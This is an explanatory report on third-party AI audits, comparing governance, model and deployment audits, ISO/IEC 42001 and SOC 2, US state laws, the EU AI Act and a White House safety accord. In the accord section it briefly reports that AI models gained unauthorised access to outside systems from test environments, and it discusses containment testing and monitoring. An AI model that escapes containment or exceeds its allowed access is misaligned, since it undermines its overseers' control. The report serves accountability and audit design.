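# Third-party AI audits: what governance, model and deployment audits examine and what each can detect

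## What a third-party AI audit is, and the three layers it can examine

In a third-party AI audit, a body independent of the AI company and its customers systematically examines evidence about the company, a model or a product, and judges that evidence against stated criteria. Some laws require audits. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of companies that use AI in employment decisions. Companies also order audits themselves, to find weaknesses or reassure buyers. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the field to a 2014 article and identifies three older practices that AI auditors can borrow from: audits of how technology firms develop software and manage quality, the testing of computer models, and safety checks of consumer goods before sale.

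AI audits can examine different things. Suppose a telephone company puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bills and contracts. The company rents access to a language model from a developer, adds written instructions and its own price lists, and puts its logo on the chatbot. An auditor could examine how the developer runs its organisation, how the model performs in tests, or how the chatbot responds to customers. A customer who reads "independently audited" on the website cannot tell which of these the auditor examined.

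### The parts of an audit

Most audit vocabulary comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) covers audits of the policies, roles and review cycles by which an organisation runs some part of its work, but audits of models and products have the same parts.

| Part | Meaning | In an audit of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
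| Auditee | The company whose organisation, model or product the auditor examines | The telephone company |
| Auditor | The person or body that examines it | An outside firm with no stake in the chatbot |
| Criteria | The standard, law or company policy that serves as the yardstick | The company's rule that the chatbot quotes only current prices |
| Scope | The organisation, system, version and period that the audit covers | The website chatbot, in the version live in March |
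| Evidence | Verifiable records, statements and observations that bear on the criteria | 400 conversations from the March log |
| Finding | The result of comparing evidence with a criterion | 12 conversations contain an outdated price |
| Conclusion | The overall result, once the auditor has weighed all the findings | The chatbot did not meet the rule in March |

The audit client is whoever requests the audit, which can be the auditee or another party, such as a regulator or a prospective customer.

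The conclusion in the example applies only to what was in scope, so it doesn't cover the company's phone app or the version of the chatbot that went live in April. It also rests on a sample, as audit conclusions generally do, because auditors have limited time and money. A reader who wants to know how often the chatbot misquotes prices would have to ask how the auditor chose the 400 conversations. A conclusion's degree of assurance is how much confidence it warrants, given the evidence behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels for stating it.

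Audit criteria are a bigger problem in AI than in older fields. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a company or system with a fixed rule, from risk audits, which look more openly for what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, because standards were still missing when they wrote and no single sector's rules fit a general-purpose model. Risk audits are useful, but they give the auditor no standard for judging conformity. The auditor often needs a substitute, such as the company's own published policy, and the conclusion can then be no stricter than that policy.

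### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an examination as third-party if the examiner is independent of the provider of the thing examined and has no interest in using it. In a first-party examination, an organisation examines itself or something it provides, or brings in an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party examination, the examiner has an interest in using the thing, as a purchaser does, or works for someone who has.

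Whether the telephone company is a first or second party therefore depends on what it examines. It conducts a second-party examination when it inspects the developer's model before signing a contract, and a first-party one when it checks its own chatbot. These classifications stay the same if it hires a well-known firm to do the work under its direction.

Regulators are a borderline case because ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers among the bodies representing users, which would make their inspections second-party, whereas ISO counts statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Under both readings, the classification depends in practice on who controls the examiner and who wants to use the product. An auditor can therefore be a third party in the formal sense even if the auditee signed the contract and pays for the audit, though the payment gives readers reason to ask about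 other safeguards.

### Evaluation, certification, attestation and accreditation

Several neighbouring words turn up in the same sentences as "audit", and companies do not always keep them apart.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether one specific claim is true. An audit can contain both. If a laboratory runs the telephone company's model through a thousand questions and reports 91% correct, that is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor compares the 91% with a criterion, checks how the laboratory obtained it and draws a conclusion.

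Certification is a body's formal statement that something meets a standard, for example that a company's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. Mökander and colleagues insist that auditing is not the same as certification, which needs a standard fixed beforehand and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. An audit can end in a critical report and no certificate. ISO/IEC note that a statement of certification does not by itself create contractual or legal guarantees, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it.

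Attestation has two meanings. ISO/IEC uses it for issuing any statement that requirements have been shown to be met, whether a company makes the statement about itself (a declaration) or a third party makes it (a certification). Accountants use it more narrowly, for a signed opinion on a company's statement about its controls, as in a SOC 2 report. The accountants' meaning is more useful for AI audits because it distinguishes a SOC 2 report from a certificate.

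Accreditation is official recognition that an auditing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), long a reference point for checking certifiers' credentials, ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Its old explanatory pages, including *What is certification?* (2021), now refer readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

Researchers also use the words loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examining technology and uses "assurance" for examining technology and process together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model. They found that fewer than half use the word "auditor", and most of those don't indicate the auditor's position or qualifications. A document's title is therefore weak evidence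 that an audit took place, and the parts in the table above are a better test.

### Governance, model and deployment audits

The best-known account of what an AI auditor should examine is the three-layer framework of Mökander and colleagues. One company trains a general-purpose model and many others adapt it, so nobody can fully assess its risks without knowing where it will be used. Mökander and colleagues still argue for auditing the earlier stages as well as the finished products. Some risks show up only in a product, but others, such as those from poorly sourced training data, are easier to manage earlier in development, and the developer remains responsible for the stages it controls.

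A governance audit examines the developer as an organisation. The auditor checks whether the structures for managing quality and risk are adequate, compiles a chronological record of the model's development (its purpose, design choices, training data and tests), and maps who is responsible for what. The auditor needs white-box access, which at this layer covers documents, staff and facilities as well as the technology. For the chatbot, a governance auditor could ask who at the developer had the power to stop the model's release and which test results that person saw.

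A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with four characteristics: performance on a range of tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. The auditor should also review the training data, and needs roughly the same access to the model as the developer has, but does not need access to the developer's internal processes. For the chatbot, the audit would test how often the underlying model states something false when it does not know the answer. They mention TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, scored as a percentage. They warn that a strong score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field, so it would not show that the model is truthful about telephone contracts.

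A deployment audit, also called an application audit, examines a product that runs on the model. It checks the product's function, meaning whether its purpose is legal and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. It also assesses the product's impact on users and others before launch, then monitors that impact continuously. Auditors often need only black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs. For the telephone company's chatbot, they could check whether customers who ask about cancelling receive the terms that apply to their own contract. A truthful model can fail this check because someone at the company uploaded last year's terms.

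Mökander and colleagues call governance audits process-oriented, and model and deployment audits performance-oriented. A governance auditor judges whether an organisation's way of working is adequate, while a model or deployment auditor observes what the model or product does. Evidence that a developer requires truthfulness tests before release therefore does not establish how often its model gives false answers, which has to be measured.

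The results of each audit are supposed to inform the others. The governance audit requires the developer to define intended and forbidden uses, and the deployment auditor checks the chatbot against them. The model audit produces a report on the model's limitations. If it records weak arithmetic, the deployment auditor should ask whether the telephone company lets the model add up bills. Logs from the live chatbot then go back to the developer, who can redesign the model and correct its model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits. The next governance audit checks whether the developer has a working process for receiving that feedback.

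*Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach* acknowledges that the layers overlap. For example, auditors at both the governance and model layers may have to review training data, because how a company collects it is a question of process, but its biases reappear in the model's behaviour. The paper also holds that each audit is necessary and that the three give effective assurance only when coordinated. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) repeats this position for systems that produce images, audio and code as well as text. Coordination is the weak point. The layers call for different skills, and the first paper accepts that different organisations may do the work, but it leaves open who should conduct the audits. A commissioner who buys three separate audits has to make sure that each auditor receives the others' results.

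The scheme has another gap, acknowledged in the paper. Its governance audit covers the model's developer but not companies like the telephone company, because so many of them build on the same models that auditing them all would be impractical. A single buyer can still order a governance audit of the firm that runs the chatbot. That is the only governance audit that would help answer a question such as who updates the price lists.

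### The division into model, system and governance levels

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses a different division, into model, system and governance levels. The paper is about internal audit, which is a first-party activity, but the division suits an outside auditor equally well. The model level covers the model's behaviour and dangerous capabilities, including whether its safeguards hold up under attack. The system level covers the technical and organisational measures around the model that are meant to detect, contain and respond to problems. The governance level covers board oversight, release decisions and the power to escalate or override.

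This system level differs from the deployment layer because it covers the developer's own controls, whereas a deployment audit covers a product, which may belong to another company. The two classifications therefore put monitoring, access control and security in different categories.

| Matter | Three-layer framework (Mökander and colleagues) | Three levels (Gomez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of live use | Deployment; the existence of a monitoring plan falls under governance | System |
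| Access control | Governance, as rules on who may use the model and how | System, including access to unreleased models |
| Security | Model, for extraction of training data; deployment, for sensitive inferences about users | System, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Response to failures | Deployment, as procedures to mitigate or report them | System |

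An order for "a system audit" is therefore ambiguous. The telephone company may expect someone to test its chatbot, while the auditor plans to inspect the developer's logging and access controls. Naming the company, the system and the version avoids the misunderstanding.

Gomez and colleagues describe what audits at each level miss. Results at the model level go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards, and a well-behaved model can still have its weights stolen. An auditor at the system level can check whether the developer would notice an attack, but not how often attacks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can fail to reflect the actual state of a company's systems. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a data breach in 2017, which had documented risk registers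 and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

Brundage and colleagues use another set of lenses: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They call the mistake that all these schemes are meant to prevent an abstraction error, which is a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part as if it stood for the whole. One common source is configuration drift, a growing difference between the system the auditor examined and the one in use. If the telephone company gives its chatbot the power to issue refunds in April, the March audit no longer describes the chatbot, even though the model is the same.

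Such errors are likely as long as attention stays on models. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. They also describe an audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer. The audit measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects), which don't show what a doctor does with the model's answer.

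## The audits on offer or required by law, sorted by layer

An audit's name is a poor guide to what the auditor examined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), for example, uses "third-party assessment" for various practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify models or systems. To find out which layer an audit covered, a reader has to check the scope, criteria, period and type of evidence in the report or certificate.

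### How to place an audit

The scope should name an organisation, a model or a product. For example, "Development and provision of language models at the Dublin office" describes an organisation's activities, a model name with a version number describes a model, and "the customer assistant on the company's website" describes a product. The scope also shows what the auditor left out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The mistake is a real one, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules for them.

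An audit's criteria usually indicate the same layer as its scope. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages its AI work, and an auditor can find that a company conforms to it without querying a model. Checking a criterion such as "at most 2% of answers are false", however, requires testing.

The period covered needs more care because one document can carry several dates. A certificate valid until 2029 rests on evidence from before its date of issue, supplemented by later checks. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over several months. A model evaluation has a test date and a model version. If a report gives neither, the reader can't connect it to the product on sale today.

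When these three items conflict or are vague, the audit's layer can be identified from the evidence the auditor collected. An auditor who read policies, minutes and test records, or interviewed staff, examined the organisation. An auditor who collected a model's answers to test questions examined the model. But if the answers came from the finished product, with its instructions, data and tools in place, the audit belongs to the deployment layer.

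Suppose the telephone company asks the developer of its chatbot's model for proof of safety and receives four documents:

- An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the "development and provision of language models". The auditors read policies and records and spoke to staff. This is a governance audit.
- A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the developer's hosting service from January to June. An accountant sampled access logs and approvals of software changes. This is also a governance audit.
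- A laboratory's report gives the rate of false answers for the version released in May, from 2,000 test questions. The work belongs to the model layer, but without a criterion it is an evaluation, not an audit.
- A consultant's letter has the title "Independent model safety review". It concludes that the developer carried out every test that its safety framework requires. The consultant read the test records and ran no tests, so despite the title this is a governance review.

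All four documents may be accurate, but none of them is about the chatbot. If the telephone company relies on them to advertise the chatbot as independently audited, its claim has no support at the deployment layer.

Readers most often need to look twice at documents like the consultant's letter, because "the model passed" can mean either that the auditor read a record of a test or that the auditor ran it. The record shows that someone at the developer reported a pass. The auditor observes the model only by repeating the test, which is called re-performance.

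Some audits combine layers, so each conclusion is best assigned to a layer separately. For example, the American accountants' institute AICPA and the standards company AIUC have announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (products that carry out tasks by themselves, such as issuing a refund). The SOC 2 examination supports conclusions about the company's controls, while the technical tests support conclusions about how the agent behaves, so a good result in one part does not make up for a missing result in the other.

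### The main kinds compared

The table covers the seven kinds of examination a buyer is most likely to meet. Two of them are not always done by a third party. A developer's own staff can run a pre-release evaluation, and the company that makes a product often does its own EU conformity assessment. A notified body, listed in the last row, is an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products.

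| Kind | Layer | Object examined | Evidence | How often repeated | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | Governance | The company's AI management system, for the activities and sites in the scope | Policies, records, interviews | Full audit every three years, with smaller yearly audits in between | The certificate and its scope, but normally not the audit report |
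| SOC 2 report | Governance | A service provider's controls over security and, if it chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Descriptions of controls and, in Type 2, samples of how they worked | Usually every year | Usually nothing; customers read the report under a confidentiality agreement |
| Review of compliance with a safety framework | Governance | Whether a frontier developer follows its own framework | Risk assessments, decision records, interviews | Every year under Illinois law from 2028, otherwise at the developer's choice | Varies, from nothing to a full report |
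| Pre-release model evaluation | Model | One version of a model, with or without its safeguards | The model's outputs in tests | For major releases, mostly at the developer's choice | Usually a summary by the developer, sometimes a report by the evaluator |
| Bias audit (New York City's Local Law 144) | Deployment | A tool that employers use in hiring or promotion | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Every year while the tool is in use | A summary of the results |
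| Certification of AI agents (AIUC-1) | Deployment, with a governance part | An agent and the controls around it | Technical tests, records of controls | Tests every quarter | The certificate |
| EU conformity assessment | Deployment, before sale, with a governance part | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management system | Technical documentation and test results; a notified body can also run tests | Before sale and after any substantial modification | A CE marking and, for most listed uses, an entry in an EU database |

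The governance rows have the least public evidence. An outsider can usually see that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate exists and what it covers, but not what the auditors found or how many records they sampled. A buyer relying on a certificate should therefore ask for the audit report, or at least a list of the controls the company declared not applicable. For a SOC 2 report, the buyer should read the exceptions, where the accountant lists the controls that failed in the sample, because the overall opinion can be favourable even when there are several.

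What gets repeated also differs between rows. The yearly audits behind a management-system certificate re-examine the organisation, which may have replaced all its models since the previous visit. Quarterly tests of an agent can catch a change in behaviour that a yearly audit would miss. Desai considers this retesting a promising step but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

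EU conformity assessment fits the three layers least neatly. It belongs at the deployment layer because it concerns a finished product with a stated purpose. But most of the assessment relies on documents and takes place before the product has ordinary users, so it is not evidence of how the product has behaved in use.

### State laws in the US: publication in California and New York, audits in Illinois

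Many AI laws use the words "assessment", "evaluation" and "independent" without requiring a third-party audit. The type of legal duty depends on who must do the examination and what the company must have at the end of it. If the company may examine itself and only has to post the result on its website, the law requires publication, not a third-party audit.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within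 15 days.

SB 53 mentions outside examiners only in its disclosure requirements. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and its report on a new model must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The disclosures are still useful to auditors, because the published framework can serve as the criteria for a governance audit and the summary of risk assessments lists test results that a model auditor could try to reproduce.

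Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that, under the law, California trusts frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. The aim is to avoid both early rules that could entrench ineffective policies and late ones that could leave the public exposed. The state is responsible for this verification, and a buyer can't assume that it has already happened for any given model. Ziosi also finds that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

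SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general can act once there is reason to suspect a false statement, but the law doesn't require an outsider to check statements before developers publish them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law doesn't require an audit. As in California, the published framework mainly concerns governance, and the developer produces the evidence itself.

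Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which California and New York do not. Ziosi counts it among the laws that SB 53 inspired. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require such audits. The rest of the Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027, so developers will publish frameworks for a year before the audits start in 2028.

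*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* outlines the Act from the viewpoint of Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for it. Developers must implement and publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, the measures against them, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year. They must also publish transparency reports before they deploy new or modified frontier models. For audits, the Act sets requirements on the auditor's access, how long records are kept and what is made public.

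These duties concern what a developer does as an organisation, so an auditor checking compliance will work mainly at the governance layer. The auditor can establish whether the developer has a framework, whether it assessed the risks the framework lists, and whether the people named in it took the decisions assigned to them. The audit covers the model layer only if the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, so readers of the first Illinois audit reports should check whether they describe repeated tests before drawing conclusions about a model's behaviour. The audit will largely miss the deployment layer, because the Act applies to frontier developers and not to companies such as the telephone company.

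The Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors with the large accounting firms, which stake their reputations when they sign off a company's accounts, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. The comparison is imperfect because accountants judge accounts against detailed standards that apply to every company. The group describes the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as the only generally recognised one for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is arguably another, but neither sets a pass mark for a model's behaviour. If Illinois auditors fall back on each developer's own framework, two developers could both receive clean audits despite having made very different promises.

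Illinois is also ahead of the states that are still deciding who may audit. California passed two measures in 2026 on standards for auditors and a state registry, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing.

### The two routes to conformity in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale or into service. High-risk systems are those intended for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and remote biometric identification, and those in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, where that law requires an outside assessment.

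Under internal control, the provider does the whole assessment itself, so this is a first-party examination. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking.

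The other route is a third-party audit by a notified body, which assesses the provider's quality management system (the governance part) and technical documentation (the product part). The provider must give it access to the data used for training and testing. The notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters. After issuing a certificate, it audits the quality management system periodically. Certificates last at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products.

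The Act prescribes internal control for every use in Annex III except biometrics. A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied European harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure set by that product's safety law, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

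A company that sells hiring software can therefore sell it across the EU without an outside audit, while an employer that uses the same software in New York City needs an independent bias audit. The EU assessment covers documentation, oversight and security as well as bias, but the provider assesses its own software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its four-digit identification number follows the letters CE in the marking, so readers can tell it from a self-assessment.

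The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments on which the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, moves the start of the Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A supplier that advertises "EU AI Act conformity" for a hiring tool in late 2026 is doing so before the law requires it to conform, and a buyer should ask which requirements the supplier assessed and against which standards.

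The telephone company's chatbot would normally fall outside these requirements. Answering questions about bills is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the main duty under the Act is to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. If the company also used an AI system to evaluate the creditworthiness of people applying for a contract, that system would be high-risk, and its provider would assess it by internal control.

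### External evaluation under the EU code of practice

Conformity assessment covers AI systems with a high-risk use. The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which such systems often run. The provider of a model with "systemic risk", broadly one of the most capable on the market, must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Act doesn't require the provider to hire an outside evaluator, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

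The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. This external testing belongs to the model layer because the evidence is the model's behaviour in tests.

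The code lets a signatory go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it shows that the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the full process. The second is when it has searched early and failed to find anyone qualified, for example after an open call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exceptions are reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but they mean that a company's signature on the code does not prove that an outsider tested a particular model.

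The results are of limited use to a buyer because the full reports are not made public. The signatory includes the evaluators' available reports in a model report for the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it used no external evaluators, it must justify that in the model report. The public gets at most a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code also largely lets each signatory set its own limits of acceptable risk, which it must define in its framework. Without the model report, a buyer may be unable to tell whether an external evaluator compared the results with those limits, as an auditor would, or only measured what the model could do.

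The code and Illinois's SB 315 therefore complement each other in the outside scrutiny of frontier developers. The code provides for outsiders to test models but leaves external assurance about a signatory's risk processes largely to the signatory's judgement. SB 315 requires outside audits of the developer, though these don't necessarily include testing the model. An Illinois audit report and an external evaluation under the code could together cover two layers, provided that both concern the same model and period.

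### The White House accord and its deadlines

The main US federal commitment to outside audits is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under its parent company, SpaceX. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

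Much of the wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits". These are lines of responsibility and have nothing to do with the governance, model and deployment layers:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent models from breaking into technical systems
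- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the fixes

The external auditor examines the company's controls, so the audit sits mainly at the governance layer, though it would fall at the system level in the alternative division by Gomez and colleagues. But the accord's wording is loose enough to allow quite different work. For example, it includes a commitment to stop models from breaking into other systems, which Mascellino links to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems from test environments, and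 Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. To check this commitment, an auditor could read the company's log of containment tests and confirm that staff had signed it, or an evaluator could put a model in the test environment and observe whether it gets out. Both could report that the controls operate as intended, but on very different evidence.

The phrase "as intended" is a further problem because it makes the company's intention the criterion. If a company designs its monitoring to review one conversation in a thousand and the monitoring does so, it operates as intended. The clause doesn't require the auditor to assess whether one in a thousand is enough to detect misuse.

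Desai calls the accord encouraging but says it doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls it helped a company design, and two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. The external-auditor clause that webindia123 reports also doesn't specify a standard, the auditor's minimum access, the interval between assessments or which models they must include. The reports go to the board committee, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish them, although the accord's stated purpose is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

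There is some reason to leave details open at this stage. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and the accord acknowledges that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that it remains hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A detailed test standard written in September could have been obsolete within months. This argument doesn't apply to the rules on conflicts of interest and publication, which don't depend on how a particular model works. Accountants and certifiers have had such rules for decades.

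The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force, and that evening the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six companies, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

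Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December commitment by signing a contract. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. This delays useful work, because an auditor has little to compare the controls with until the company has written those standards. An auditor who starts in January could review the design of the controls, but to conclude that they work, the auditor would need records from a period when the controls were operating, as in a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

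In early 2027, developers may therefore tell buyers that they have an independent safety auditor under the White House accord. This can be true before the auditor has examined anything. The telephone company should ask the developer what the contract covers, which criteria the auditor will use, what period is under review, when the first report is due and whether customers may read it.

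## Conducting a governance audit

A governance auditor works with documents, records and interviews. Reading the policies is quick, but finding records that could show whether staff follow them takes most of the effort. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has the most established procedure for such audits. The developer of the telephone company's model can serve as the example.

### An ISO/IEC 42001 certification from scope to renewal

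The steps come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A company that already holds a certificate for quality or information security will recognise them.

The developer first proposes a scope. Suppose it has offices in Dublin and Toronto and applies for certification of "development and provision of language models at the Dublin office". The certifier checks that this matches what the office does and works out how many days the audit needs. A narrow scope can leave out the most important decisions. If managers in Toronto decide which models to release, a certificate for Dublin covers model training but not release decisions. The auditor should therefore ask which decisions about the work in scope are made elsewhere.

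In stage 1 the auditor reviews documents: the AI policy, the risk assessment, the assessments of how the company's AI systems could affect people and society, and the statement of applicability. The statement of applicability lists the controls the company uses and explains why it left out any of the 38 in the standard's Annex A. The auditor also checks that the company has planned and carried out an internal audit and a management review, because a system that hasn't been examined internally is rarely ready for an external audit. Stage 1 can reveal that a policy is missing or that two documents assign responsibility for the same decision to different people, but not whether anyone follows the documents.

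Stage 2 normally takes place on site and tests whether the developer follows its own procedures. Suppose the procedure requires an impact assessment and a signed approval from the head of safety before every release, and the deployment log lists 40 releases in the past year. The auditor picks eight of them and asks for both documents for each. The auditor should choose the sample from the log rather than from the folder of approvals, because a release that skipped approval would not appear in the folder.

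Interviews fill in what the records leave out. General questions such as "Do you follow the release policy?" usually get a yes, but an engineer who describes the last release hour by hour may mention a shortcut that isn't in any procedure.

If two of the eight releases lack an impact assessment, the auditor records a nonconformity, stating the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. Several minor ones under the same requirement can add up to a major one. The developer must then correct the fault, here by carrying out the missing assessments, and remove its cause, for example by changing a release tool that lets staff publish a model without an assessment.

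The certifier must verify that any major nonconformity has been fixed before it grants a certificate. If it can't do this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the company's plan for a fix. A company can therefore hold a new certificate while known minor faults are still open, which is another reason for a buyer to ask for the audit report.

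Someone who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The first surveillance visit must take place within 12 months of that decision, and at least one must follow in each calendar year after that. On these visits the auditor checks the remedies for earlier nonconformities, the company's internal audits, complaints, changes to the organisation, and a selection of other requirements. Before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers the whole management system again, including its record over the three years.

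### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of the certifier

A certificate means little if the auditor doesn't understand AI work well enough to know which records to ask for. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI requirements, mainly about competence, to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The people who plan the audit, carry it out and decide on the certificate must between them know how organisations develop and use AI systems, what risks these systems create, and how ISO/IEC 42001 deals with those risks. The standard also requires audit time to reflect the size and complexity of the organisation's AI work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from offering consultancy on management systems, so they can't certify a system they helped to set up.

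In practice, accreditation bodies enforce these rules by checking certifiers against them. An unaccredited firm can issue a document that looks much like an accredited certificate. Accreditation is specific to a standard, so a firm may be accredited to certify information security but not AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer should check that the accreditation body's entry for the certifier lists AI management systems.

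### A SOC 2 examination and its opinion

In a SOC 2 examination, the company's management first writes a description of its service and the controls around it. Management also asserts that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. An accountant then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on both claims.

Suppose the company's description includes the control "two engineers approve every change to the live system". In a Type 1 examination dated 30 June, the accountant checks that the company has put this control in place by that day and that it would meet the relevant criterion if it worked as described. The accountant doesn't check whether two engineers approved the changes made in May. In a Type 2 examination covering January to June, the accountant obtains a list of all changes in those months, checks that the list is complete, draws a sample and looks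 for two approvals on each sampled change.

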